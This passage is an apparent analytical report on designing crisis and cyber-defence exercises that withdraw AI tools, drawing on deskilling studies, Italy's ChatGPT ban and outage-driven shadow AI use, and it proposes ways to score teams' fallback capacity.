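The attacks make Locked Shields a better test of capacity than Cyber Storm. If a Cyber Storm player says they would isolate a server, a controller has to decide what happens next, whereas Locked Shields defenders have to isolate it before the red team reaches it. CCDCOE expected about 8,000 attacks in 2026. If that total covers all 16 teams evenly, each faced about 500 in two days, so defenders would have good reason to want AI to sort their alerts.

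The public learns less about what went wrong in Locked Shields than in Cyber Storm. CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) names the three highest-scoring teams but no weaknesses the exercise exposed. Dan Ungureanu, the exercise director, told SecurityWeek that a high score reflects teamwork, technical skill and good decisions under pressure, but not a country's overall readiness. Teams change from year to year, and the exercise is too short to show a nation's long-term capabilities.

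### How AI has appeared so far

In national exercises, AI has already been the attacker's weapon, the system under attack and the defender's assistant, and organisers have used it to help run the exercises.

The US Army's second AI tabletop exercise, AI TTX 2.0, gave AI to both sides. In the scenario, an adversary in a future Indo-Pacific crisis used AI to launch continuous attacks that adapted faster than human defenders could respond. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), 14 senior executives from technology companies met Army leaders at the Pentagon for half a day on 27 April 2026 to identify existing AI tools that could give the Army's defenders an advantage.

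The exercise was meant to speed up the Army's adoption of AI agents for cyber defence. Participants included executives from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies that sell AI or security products, although the head of Army Cyber Command said that none of his 19 points for follow-up was a specific product. The Army hoped to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days. Units that adopt tools this quickly should first write down how they do the work without them.

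In *Red Kraken*, an exercise run by the think tank CSIS on 21 July, members of two US House committees played the US government during a crisis over Taiwan. A custom AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations played the Chinese government. Like RAND's exercises with rogue AI agents, this tested how officials respond to a hostile AI.

In CISA's two AI tabletop exercises, AI was the target. The first, a four-hour exercise on 13 June 2024, brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). They discussed a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. The second tested a draft of CISA's playbook for such incidents with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adopting AI.

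The objectives listed in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* mostly concern how companies and governments share information and work together, but one also covers an organisation's resilience during and after a serious AI incident. This comes close to fallback capacity, but in a tabletop exercise nobody has to do the affected work without the AI system.

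Exercises have also given defenders AI tools to assist them, though much of the public information about this comes from the companies that supply the tools. Defence Cyber Marvel, a British military exercise controlled from Singapore, involved more than 2,500 people from 29 countries over five days in February 2026. Garside (2026), in *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*, writes that his company, Elastic, provided up to 40 blue teams with security software that he calls AI-powered.

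The organisers restricted the teams' use of the software until near the end of the exercise. At first, it could warn them about malicious activity but could not block it automatically. The organisers also switched off one detection feature because it would have found most of the red teams' hidden programs. Garside attributes these limits to the software's effectiveness, which is a supplier's view of its own product.

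This was the closest any of these exercises came to withholding automated help from defenders. Its purpose was to give the attackers a chance, not to test fallback capacity. It restricted automatic detection and blocking, and losing those features is a different problem from losing an assistant that explains alerts and drafts reports. Comparing the teams' results before and after the change would also reveal little about the software's value, because the red teams already had a strong foothold by then.

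The organisers of Locked Shields are working towards more automation. The 2025 edition included "AI-driven narratives", and in 2026 CCDCOE used AI in key parts of the exercise. Ungureanu told SecurityWeek that the centre's internal AI research was bringing it closer to "a fully automated Blue Team". Participants have also experimented with AI. Dynatrace's *Inside Locked Shields 2026* (2026) links blue-team defence with AI experimentation at the Partners' Run, which CCDCOE organised in March 2026. These examples show interest in AI defenders, but not how well they work or how a team would manage without them.

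The US National Guard's annual exercise, Cyber Shield, also included AI in July 2026. *Cyber Shield 2026 validates Guard cyber readiness for critical infrastructure defense* (Ramírez-Rodríguez, 2026) describes this as a way to expose participants to technologies that are changing network defence. This is a reasonable first aim, since people need to learn a tool before an exercise can usefully take it away.

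No public account describes a national exercise that took AI tools away from players to see whether they could still do the work. Governments may have run one in secret or without publishing the results. The publicly documented exercises introduced AI, attacked it or used it as an opponent.

A new CISA programme may be the easiest place to add the loss of AI to an exercise. MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises* reports that the agency is preparing tabletop exercises to help infrastructure operators isolate compromised systems and restore essential services. On 13 October, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, urged operators to decide the minimum level of operations they must maintain during a crisis. The programme covers cyberattacks and natural disasters in general, but an operator could add an AI system to the systems it has to isolate, then ask whether it could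 still meet its minimum.

### Suspending an AI provider in Cyber Storm

An inject that withdraws an AI tool would fit Cyber Storm's existing method. Suppose attackers have hit a state's tax, health and transport departments. CISA notes that such a state may have to report to the US Treasury and the federal departments of health, homeland security and transportation. In the exercise, the state's security office would use an AI assistant to turn one incident log into a separate report for each federal agency. Exercise control would then announce that the assistant's provider had suspended service.

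| Time | Inject | What observers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 10:00 | The provider announces that a government order has suspended its service, with no return date | Whether someone confirms the message and warns every team that uses the assistant |
| Day 1, 11:00 | The reseller that sold the assistant replies that it cannot restore access | Whether anyone knows the contract or has another contact |
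| Day 1, 13:00 | Two federal departments ask for their reports | Whether staff can write accurate reports from the log, and whether the two agree |
| Day 1, 15:00 | A simulated journalist asks whether the state has lost track of the attack | Whether the press office can get a correct answer in time |
| Day 2, 09:00 | The provider offers access to an older model | Who can accept the offer, and how they test the model first |
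| Day 2, 15:00 | The original service returns | Whether staff check its work before relying on it again |

The first and fifth injects are based on the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when customers lost the newest model but could still use an older one. The second is based on Cyber Storm IX, in which some participants had no direct contact at their cloud provider. Planners would need to propose the sequence early, because they developed the events list for the 2024 exercise four months before play.

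The main difficulty is that the assistant would still work. Cyber Storm never touches live systems, and players take part from their own offices, so exercise control cannot turn the tool off from Virginia. If players only promise not to use it, some may forget or cheat. The state's own planners could suspend the players' accounts during the exercise, as long as colleagues doing real work kept theirs. Unless the accounts are suspended, the third inject tests whether somebody assigns the reports, but it may not test whether staff can write them without the assistant.

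Employees of the AI company could answer questions in the simulation cell, as cloud companies' staff did in 2024. They might receive few questions, since the cloud staff received far fewer than expected. CISA could not tell exactly why. Some organisations may have managed without help, while others had not discovered the cloud problem before the exercise ended. Sending a suspension notice directly to every player at a fixed time would rule out the second explanation.

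Cyber Storm could give a rough picture of how many hospitals, food companies and state agencies depend on one AI provider, which no single organisation can discover by itself. Exercise control could send all 200 organisations the same notice and ask each to list, within two hours, the essential tasks that had stopped. The answers would probably be incomplete. In 2024, participants worried about confidentiality and legal liability when they shared information with the government, and a company may be reluctant to admit that it cannot manage without a chatbot. Organisers could reduce this problem by publishing only totals for each sector.

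The exercise could also show whether organisations' backup plans conflict. If 80 of them intend to switch to the same alternative provider, that provider's staff in the simulation cell can say whether they would accept so many new customers at once. Their answer would still be an estimate, because the exercise would not put the real load on the service.

Cyber Storm's organisers could not measure how much losing AI slowed people down or reduced the quality of their work unless they added a comparison. Two states might receive different attacks, have different numbers of staff and use their assistants for different tasks, and any of these differences could explain why one finishes its reports three hours after the other. Organisers could give several states the same log and let only half of them use the assistant, but this would be a separate experiment within the larger exercise.

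Three days may also be too short to resolve a suspension that involves the government. In 2024, the exercise ended before players could see full activation of the federal group that coordinates the response to a major cyber incident. A state that asked for an emergency exemption from the suspension order might therefore not get an answer before the exercise ended.

### Cutting the AI assistant in Locked Shields

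The organisers of Locked Shields build the networks that the teams defend, so the exercise avoids the problem of tools that keep working. They could give every blue team the same AI assistant inside the simulated network and let the teams practise with it before the exercise. The assistant would explain alerts, suggest which to investigate first and draft incident reports.

Exercise control could then cut the assistant for eight of the 16 teams, chosen at random, from 11:00 to 13:00 on the first day, and for the other eight during the same hours on the second day. All the teams would face the same attacks and lose the assistant for the same length of time, which matters in a competition. The organisers could compare each team's performance with and without the assistant. They would also see whether teams do better on the second day because they have had more practice.

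Defence Cyber Marvel suggests that organisers could withdraw an AI assistant from all teams at once by changing a single setting. The blue teams' security software ran on one shared system, with a separate workspace for each team. To give the teams access to data from a second network, organisers changed one setting and applied it to everyone.

The number of attacks makes the comparison much more informative than the exercise with two duty teams in the ice-storm centre. If each team faces 500 attacks over two eight-hour days, about 62 will come in a two-hour period. Suppose teams normally notice 80 per cent of them. With 16 teams, the 95 per cent margin of error on the average difference between working with and without the assistant would be about 3.5 percentage points. A ten-point fall in the share noticed would be well outside that margin.

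That calculation treats each attack as a separate event, but real attacks are connected, because an intruder who gets past one defence can then reach several other systems. A team that misses the first step may also miss the next ten, so the true margin would be wider. The organisers could estimate the true margin by counting each connected series of attacks once.

Organisers would also have to decide what working without AI means. Garside reports that Elastic's system received up to 800,000 records of computer activity per second across the 40 teams in Defence Cyber Marvel, or about 20,000 per team. The officers in the ice-storm centre can start reading their reports themselves, but no defender can read 20,000 records a second. The fallback in network defence has to be older software, such as fixed rules that raise an alert when a known pattern appears. Organisers should leave those rules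 running and remove only the AI that interprets the alerts, because removing both would mostly show that people can't read the records fast enough.

Organisers could also let the red team disable the assistant, as a real attacker might. This would test whether defenders protect their own AI, but it would spoil the comparison, because the weakest teams would probably lose the assistant first and then do worse for reasons unrelated to its absence. Organisers who want to measure fallback capacity should decide when teams lose the assistant, rather than leaving that to the red team.

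A two-hour cut would show how quickly defenders notice the loss, how they divide the alerts and whether they start to miss attacks. It could not show whether they could keep working without AI for a week, or whether government officials could brief a minister without it. The teams also include cyber specialists whose manual skills may be better than those of staff in a typical security office.

The results could look even better because the assistant is new to the teams. Teams that had used it only in practice sessions would have had little time to lose skills or reorganise their work around it, so they might barely notice its removal. Organisers could get a more realistic result by asking teams to bring the AI tools they already use at work. But they would have less control over the comparison, because the tools would differ and a team taking part from its own country could keep one running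 on another computer.

A fully automated blue team would allow a harder test. The software could defend a network for a day and a half while people watched, and exercise control could then stop it during an attack and tell the people to take over. If the network were the average size for 2025, they would be responsible for about 470 systems. They would have to find out what the software had changed on each one before they could safely change anything.

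## How people perform when AI help disappears

Suppose the ice-storm officers normally pass on 18 of every 20 urgent reports to the director, but in an exercise without the summariser they pass on 13. From that drop of five, the director can estimate how much worse the next briefing without it is likely to be. If the officers passed on 15 before the centre bought the summariser, their unaided performance has fallen by only two. That decline may reflect fading skill, but staff turnover or busier storms could also explain it. To find out whether AI caused a decline, researchers compare people who had it with similar people who never did, preferably after assigning them at random. Studies of AI removal use all three comparisons.

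### Colonoscopists working without AI

The main evidence of skill loss among working professionals comes from colonoscopy. Doctors pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. It turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unassisted work before and after they began using it.

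Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months after they got it, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove this fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths.

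The main alternative explanation is a heavier workload. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), warned that this increase might have affected the results.

The examinations with AI switched on somewhat support his warning. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, compared with 28.4 per cent without AI a few months earlier. They may have lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else about those months may have lowered detection both with and without AI. The difference could also be due to chance.

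A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of performance. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. This measure differs from the Polish one, so the figures in this table can be compared only within each row.

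| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegians did better with AI and, judging by the table, kept some of the gain. But three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the final figure mostly reflects the other four. When the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, the group's final performance was almost the same as before AI. Across both groups, six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is also compatible with a moderate loss, from 28 to about 23 per cent.

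Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore fade once people get used to working without AI. An exercise usually resembles the Polish situation, because the officers will have used the summariser until exercise control switches it off. If the explanation is right, performance should be worst at the start of an outage and then recover, but neither study tracked performance over the course of an outage. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, and people who make little use of a tool should lose little when it is withdrawn.

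Evidence on other clinical skills is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence about skill after exposure to AI. Beginners may respond differently from experts. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained conventionally, but it compared only six doctors.

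### Students and programmers who lost a language model

Randomised trials can show more convincingly whether AI caused a difference, because they include people who never had it. But most test how well people learn something new, and few test whether people forget what they already knew.

*Generative AI can harm learning* reports a trial in which students practised mathematics with or without help from GPT-4. A plain version of the chatbot improved their practice results by 48 per cent, and a version with safeguards for learning improved them by 127 per cent. After the researchers took the chatbots away, students who had used the plain version did 17 per cent worse than students who had practised without a chatbot. The safeguards largely prevented this loss.

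*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest to a withdrawal inject, because the AI disappeared without warning. In the first experiment, 354 people recruited online worked through 15 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5, preloaded with the answers, in a sidebar for the first 12 problems and then had to do the last three alone. They solved 57 per cent of those three and skipped 20 per cent, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

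Part of that gap probably came from how the researchers selected participants. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it, which left more weak solvers in the AI group.

A second experiment with 667 people fixed this by testing everyone on easy problems before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71 against 77 per cent). The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers report the same general pattern in a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

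How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those who had it said they used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the tool, and their choice probably also reflects ability. People who had the AI but reported never using it solved 89 per cent. Both they and the comparison group had done all the problems unaided, yet they scored well above it, most likely because strong solvers saw no need to ask for help.

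These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short for participants to lose their skill with fractions. The group without AI had just practised on a dozen problems, which was more practice than the AI group got. Some people in the AI group may also have been annoyed to lose the tool. Participants earned the same whether their answers were right or wrong, so they had little reason to persist, and much less than officers dealing with a failing hospital would have.

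Results for other tasks vary. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, describes one by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later quiz and did not finish the work significantly faster. The review also describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a test without help. Those who had previously used an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain came mainly from people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to write text lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

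*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no harm after AI was removed. Participants diagnosed a problem with or without AI, then everyone answered questions about it unaided. Less educated participants did modestly better if they had used AI. The questions came immediately afterwards and concerned the same problem, so they tested what people had taken in from the work, whereas an officer who loses the summariser has to deal with reports that no AI has processed.

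Good results with AI are a poor guide to who will perform well without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of competitive programmers, points out that two people can produce the same assisted work while one learns from the AI and the other merely delegates to it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles did better with AI than they later did alone. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

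*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that, among 97 people, those who did better with AI tended to do worse without it, with a moderate correlation of −0.31. People who had used AI also rated their success in the unassisted round more highly than people who had never had it, although they did not perform reliably better. A manager who asks staff whether they could work without the summariser may therefore get an overconfident answer.

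### Why performance falls

People worried about losing skills to machines long before language models existed. Airline pilots have used autopilots for decades, and a pilot who mostly monitors one gets less practice at flying by hand. The Missouri aircrews who went back to clocks and paper charts had a similar problem with navigation. People who take over from automation may be slow for several reasons, and an exercise should try to distinguish those reasons because each calls for a different remedy.

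Some people have never learned the task or have not practised it for years. An officer who joined after the summariser was introduced may never have ranked 200 reports by hand. That officer needs training, because they will not improve much during a two-hour outage.

Some people still have the skill but have stopped paying full attention. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who work with AI become less motivated and less focused, and feel less responsible, when they later work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. This kind of lapse should pass fairly quickly once people know they have no backup.

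A person can also be skilled and attentive but not know what has been happening. When the summariser stops at 2:40 p.m., the officers may not know which shelters already have generators, because they have read only its conclusions. They will work slowly until they have reconstructed the situation. Exercise control can test for this by giving one team an accurate one-page account of the situation when the tool is cut off. If that team soon works much faster than a team without the page, the missing knowledge was a large part of the problem, and the centre should keep a running log that does not depend on AI.

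None of these studies compares how quickly different skills fade, though this would help planners. A reasonable guess is that officers will lose the ability to do what the AI does for them, such as ranking reports, before they lose skills they still use every day, such as telephoning a road crew. Organisers can check this by having officers rank reports and draft a briefing as separate tasks.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

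Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. Economists used the block to study what happens when many workers lose an AI tool at once. They compared the public activity of software developers in Italy on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with that of developers in nearby countries who still had ChatGPT. The comparison shows how far work fell short of what people would have done with the tool. It does not measure how well the Italians had worked before ChatGPT existed.

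*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, then recovered. This figure covers only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day, normally about 2.4 per cent, fell by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their output showed no significant change.

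The same economists then replaced that analysis with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users over four working days and found no significant overall change in how much they produced. Less experienced users became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The economists suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code they could not recognise as faulty, or had distracted them.

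*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban to four weeks after it. Output fell by 6.4 per cent, with the largest losses among less experienced developers. Developers also took up fewer new programming languages.

| Analysis | Period without ChatGPT | Output overall | Less experienced users | More experienced users |
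|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | First two working days | Releases halved; broader measures unclear | No clear change | Fewer releases |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | First four working days | No clear change, but fewer reported problems resolved | Output rose | Fewer reported problems resolved |
| Bonabi and colleagues | Four weeks | Down 6.4 per cent | Largest fall in output | Smaller fall in output |

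The papers may disagree because they cover different periods. Bonabi and colleagues argue that software projects move through cycles of design, coding and testing, so four days is too short to see the full effect. The comparison countries and measures of output also differ. In both of their papers, Kreitmeir and Raschky measure a user's experience by the age of their GitHub account, a crude guide to seniority.

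All these averages include developers who never used ChatGPT, so they don't show the effect on those who did. Suppose a quarter of the Italian developers relied on it and nobody else was affected. An average fall of 6.4 per cent would then mean a fall of about 26 per cent among those who relied on it. The share of users is unknown, so the size of the effect on them is also unknown.

The ban was also a mild test. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so few people could have lost much skill by relying on it. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, and the chatbots Claude and Bard. The ban was therefore more like losing one provider than losing AI altogether.

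People also found ways around Italy's ChatGPT ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2023 paper reports a rise in Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and in use of Tor, which hides a user's location. These figures are for the whole country, so they do not show how many developers regained access to ChatGPT, but the researchers had no security product to sell.

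### Shadow AI in the Microsoft 365 outage

The more recent evidence on workarounds comes from CultureAI and Harmonic Security, which sell tools for monitoring and controlling how employees use AI. Both published figures after the 2026 Microsoft 365 outage. ITPro reports that CultureAI found one in eleven users of Microsoft's Copilot switched to another AI tool. Of those who switched, 40 per cent used free accounts or tools that needed no account, and a third of that group entered personal or sensitive business data.

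In an organisation with 1,000 Copilot users, these proportions would mean that about 91 people switched, 36 of them used free tools and 12 put sensitive data into them. Just one of those 12 could do serious damage by pasting in a list of patients. The other 909 or so users did not visibly switch. They may have waited, worked without AI, used a phone that CultureAI could not monitor, or not needed Copilot that day.

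Harmonic Security reported a 120 per cent spike in Copilot users visiting free AI tools. Without the starting number, we can't tell whether that means a rise from ten people to 22 or from 1,000 to 2,200. ITPro does not explain how either company collected its data, and both have a commercial reason to emphasise the danger.

Specialists quoted by ITPro advise organisations to choose an approved alternative before an outage, so that nobody has to find one under pressure. Michael Marriott of Harmonic Security would also let employees use a free chatbot for public material but block confidential documents. An exercise can test such a plan by checking how many people know what the approved alternative is and can log in to it.

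Neither company measured how much work people completed during the outage, with or without a substitute. No public study appears to have measured people's output during an ordinary chatbot outage.

### What an exercise should expect

Organisers can expect a team to do less work, or do it less well, without a useful AI tool than with one. The trials with students and online volunteers support this fairly strongly, and the longer study of the Italian ban points the same way. Organisers can only infer how large the drop would be in an emergency centre, because the studies tested people on fractions, polyp detection and coding. It is uncertain whether the team would also perform worse than it did before it had AI, because the Polish and Norwegian results disagree.

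Losing AI help will probably affect some people more than others. In Norway, individual doctors' performance changed in opposite directions, and in the fraction experiments, results differed according to how people had used the AI. But the evidence does not show whether senior or junior staff lose more, and the two main studies of Italy's ban reached opposite conclusions. In the ice-storm centre, veterans might cope better because they remember the old method, or recent recruits might because they have just finished training. Organisers should record each person's length of service and usual use of the tool before the exercise, and put both veterans and recent recruits on every team.

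Some participants will probably look for another AI tool. The Italian data and the vendors' figures both show that this happens, but neither provides a reliable estimate of how often. Organisers should therefore not plan around a rate of one in eleven. In a small duty team, even one officer who does this could change the result of the exercise.

### Lost skill and lost staff

If a centre has used AI to reduce its staff, practice cannot restore its old capacity. Suppose that 14 officers each read 15 reports an hour, or 210 in total, before the centre introduced an AI summariser and cut ten posts. When exercise control switches the summariser off, the remaining four officers are out of practice and read 12 reports each, or 48 an hour. Even at their old speed, they would read only 60.

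The centre's officers now read 162 fewer reports an hour than before. Training could bring each officer back to 15 an hour, which would recover 12 of those reports. The other 150 were lost because the centre has ten fewer posts. If the organisers record only the total drop, managers may pay for training and be surprised when the next exercise goes almost as badly.

Counting reports per officer as well as per team separates the two losses, but only if the centre knows how fast its officers used to work. Many organisations will not have kept that record. They could give the same simulated reports to a neighbouring centre that has never used a summariser, although its staff may differ in other ways. They could also test former officers who left before the summariser arrived, but those officers will be out of practice too.

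If most of the loss comes from having fewer staff, the centre can either find more people to read reports or take in fewer reports, as in a three-day outage. It could keep a list of former staff willing to return in an emergency. These people and any officers borrowed from other agencies would need to practise the manual method before a storm, because the four people on duty would have no time to teach them during one.

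## How to score fallback capacity

Most scored exercises reward results regardless of how participants achieved them. A team whose AI did nearly all the work can score as highly as one that could have managed without it. To measure fallback capacity, organisers can borrow from existing scoring systems, but they also have to record performance while the AI is withdrawn and decide what to compare it with.

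### What existing exercises reward

Locked Shields has one of the most detailed scoring systems that organisers have described publicly. According to *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (2022), written by people who helped run it, blue teams earned points mainly for keeping services working, resisting attacks, digital forensics, written reports, and legal and media tasks. Technical work usually accounted for 65 to 75 per cent of the score. Keeping services working and resisting attacks carried equal weight, because a team could otherwise protect its systems by taking them offline.

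*Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises* (Pihelgas, 2019) gives the formula that Locked Shields then used to score uptime. W is the weight the organisers gave each service according to its importance, and U is the share of the exercise for which the service worked, from 0 to 1.

points = W × W^(U − 1)

A service with a weight of 1,000 earned about 933 points if it worked 99 per cent of the time, but only about 500 at 90 per cent. The penalty was harsh because companies commonly expect their systems to run 99.9 per cent of the time.

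In 2021 the organisers replaced this formula with an S-shaped curve. They reasoned that users tolerate a short interruption, then quickly lose patience, and finally stop caring whether a service works 5 or 10 per cent of the time. The 2022 paper calls this a hypothesis that needs more research. It is still useful for scoring the loss of AI, because half the normal output may have much more or much less than half the normal value.

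None of the published categories deducts points for relying on AI. If an assistant sorts the alerts and drafts the reports, the team gets the credit. The team's dependence would affect its score only if the assistant failed during play. If that failure took down a 1,000-point service for two of the 16 hours, the service would have earned about 422 points under the old formula.

CCDCOE announced a redesigned scoring system for 2025 "rewarding collaboration and resilience". The announcement doesn't list categories or weights, so it is unclear whether a team would now lose points for depending on a single tool.

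Defence Cyber Marvel, the British military exercise, scores teams on system availability, attack detection, incident reporting and system restoration, according to Garside. Restoration comes closest to measuring fallback capacity because teams have to recover something they have lost. But teams can use AI to restore systems, and AI-powered security software helps directly with detection, so a team could do well on all four measures even if it didn't know how to work without AI.

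The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) is US federal guidance on designing and evaluating exercises. Its *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020) defines four ratings, which the table applies to the ice-storm centre after it loses its summariser.

| Rating | What it means | Possible result in the ice-storm centre |
|---|---|---|
| Performed without challenges | The team achieved the objective safely, within the rules and without harming other work | Urgent reports reach the director on time |
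| Performed with some challenges | The same, but evaluators found ways to work better | Urgent reports arrive on time, although officers sometimes read the same report twice |
| Performed with major challenges | The team achieved the objective but harmed other work, added safety risks or broke rules | Urgent reports arrive on time because officers pasted them into an unapproved chatbot |
| Unable to be performed | The team did not achieve the objective | The director never hears about the failing hospital |

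A team that has AI throughout the exercise can earn the top rating even if it depends on AI completely. Evaluators can at least use the third rating to record shadow AI, if the centre has a rule against it and somebody notices.

Organisers can adapt these ratings by changing the target. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) builds each target from a task, the amount of work and a time limit. An emergency centre could add a condition so that a team could not meet the target by relying on the summariser: "Without AI, pass at least nine in ten urgent reports to the director within 30 minutes, while 80 reports an hour arrive."

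Ratings also lose detail when evaluators combine them. TRB's *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2026), a form from the US Transportation Research Board, uses the same four ratings for individual tasks, followed by one overall rating. If officers write good briefings but take two hours to notice that the tool has failed, the overall rating may hide the delay.

CISA's report on the 2024 Cyber Storm exercise lists findings but does not score the organisations that took part. Federal agencies practised using a national scoring system, but it rates cyber incidents, not the people responding to them. Evaluators could record that a company could not cope without its AI provider, much as they recorded confusion about cloud services, but without a score nobody could tell whether the company had improved by the next exercise.

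### Measures for the loss of AI

Five measures cover most of what an organisation needs to know when it loses an AI tool.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Time to notice | Time from the start of the failure until someone tells the team that the tool has failed or is unreliable |
| Time to safe manual control | Time from the start of the failure until staff hold the operation within its safety limits without AI |
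| Share of demand met | Work completed divided by work that arrived |
| Error rate | Items handled wrongly divided by all items handled |
| Backlog | Items still waiting at a given time |

Organisers should define each measure before the exercise begins. FedScoop's commentary on cyber exercises, *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), points out that one team may count an alert as a success while another requires investigation and containment. Time to notice can be ambiguous in the same way. An officer may suspect at 2:45 that the summariser has failed but say nothing until 3:05. The definition in the table uses 3:05, because colleagues could not act on the suspicion before they heard it.

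The centre needs written limits that define safe manual control. It might require each briefing to be no more than ten minutes late and no urgent report to wait more than half an hour. The team should meet both limits for two briefings in a row, since it could produce one good briefing by neglecting everything else. Suppose the summariser fails at 2:40, the three o'clock briefing is 25 minutes late, and the team stays within both limits from 3:30 onwards. Its time to safe manual control is 50 minutes, counted from the moment the tool fails because the public may be at risk before anyone notices the failure.

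Error rates can mislead when people handle less work. Suppose officers using AI read 80 reports in an hour and put four in the wrong order of urgency, an error rate of 5 per cent. Without AI they read 45 and misjudge four, or 9 per cent. The rate rises although the number of mistakes is the same, and it leaves out the 35 reports they didn't read, one of which might concern the failing hospital. Organisers should therefore also record what share of all urgent reports the team missed, whether officers misjudged them or never opened them.

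Organisers also need to record timeliness and quality separately. If a late briefing automatically gets zero, they cannot tell whether its author was slow or did not understand the situation. The 2022 Locked Shields paper suggests some tolerance after a deadline, since a leader dealing with an attack might reasonably report five or ten minutes late. It also suggests giving fewer points for reports submitted far too early, because the information may be out of date by the time someone uses it.

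Locked Shields changed its scoring to separate the quality of work from its importance. In earlier years, a score of 1,600 might have been out of 3,200 and a score of 350 out of 360, so the lower number represented far better work. Evaluators now grade each aspect of a task from 0 to 12, and the system converts the grade into points according to the task's importance. An emergency centre could grade a briefing and a shelter notice on the same scale, then give the briefing more weight. It should keep the original grades so that managers can see which task went badly.

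### A worked example

Suppose a smaller centre receives 80 reports an hour. Its officers can handle 120 an hour with AI and 45 without it. Before the centre introduced AI, they could handle 60. Their current unaided rate is 37.5% of their rate with AI, 75% of their rate before AI, and about 56% of the rate at which reports arrive.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted level | 45 ÷ 120 | 38 per cent |
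| Pre-AI baseline | 45 ÷ 60 | 75 per cent |
| Demand | 45 ÷ 80 | 56 per cent |

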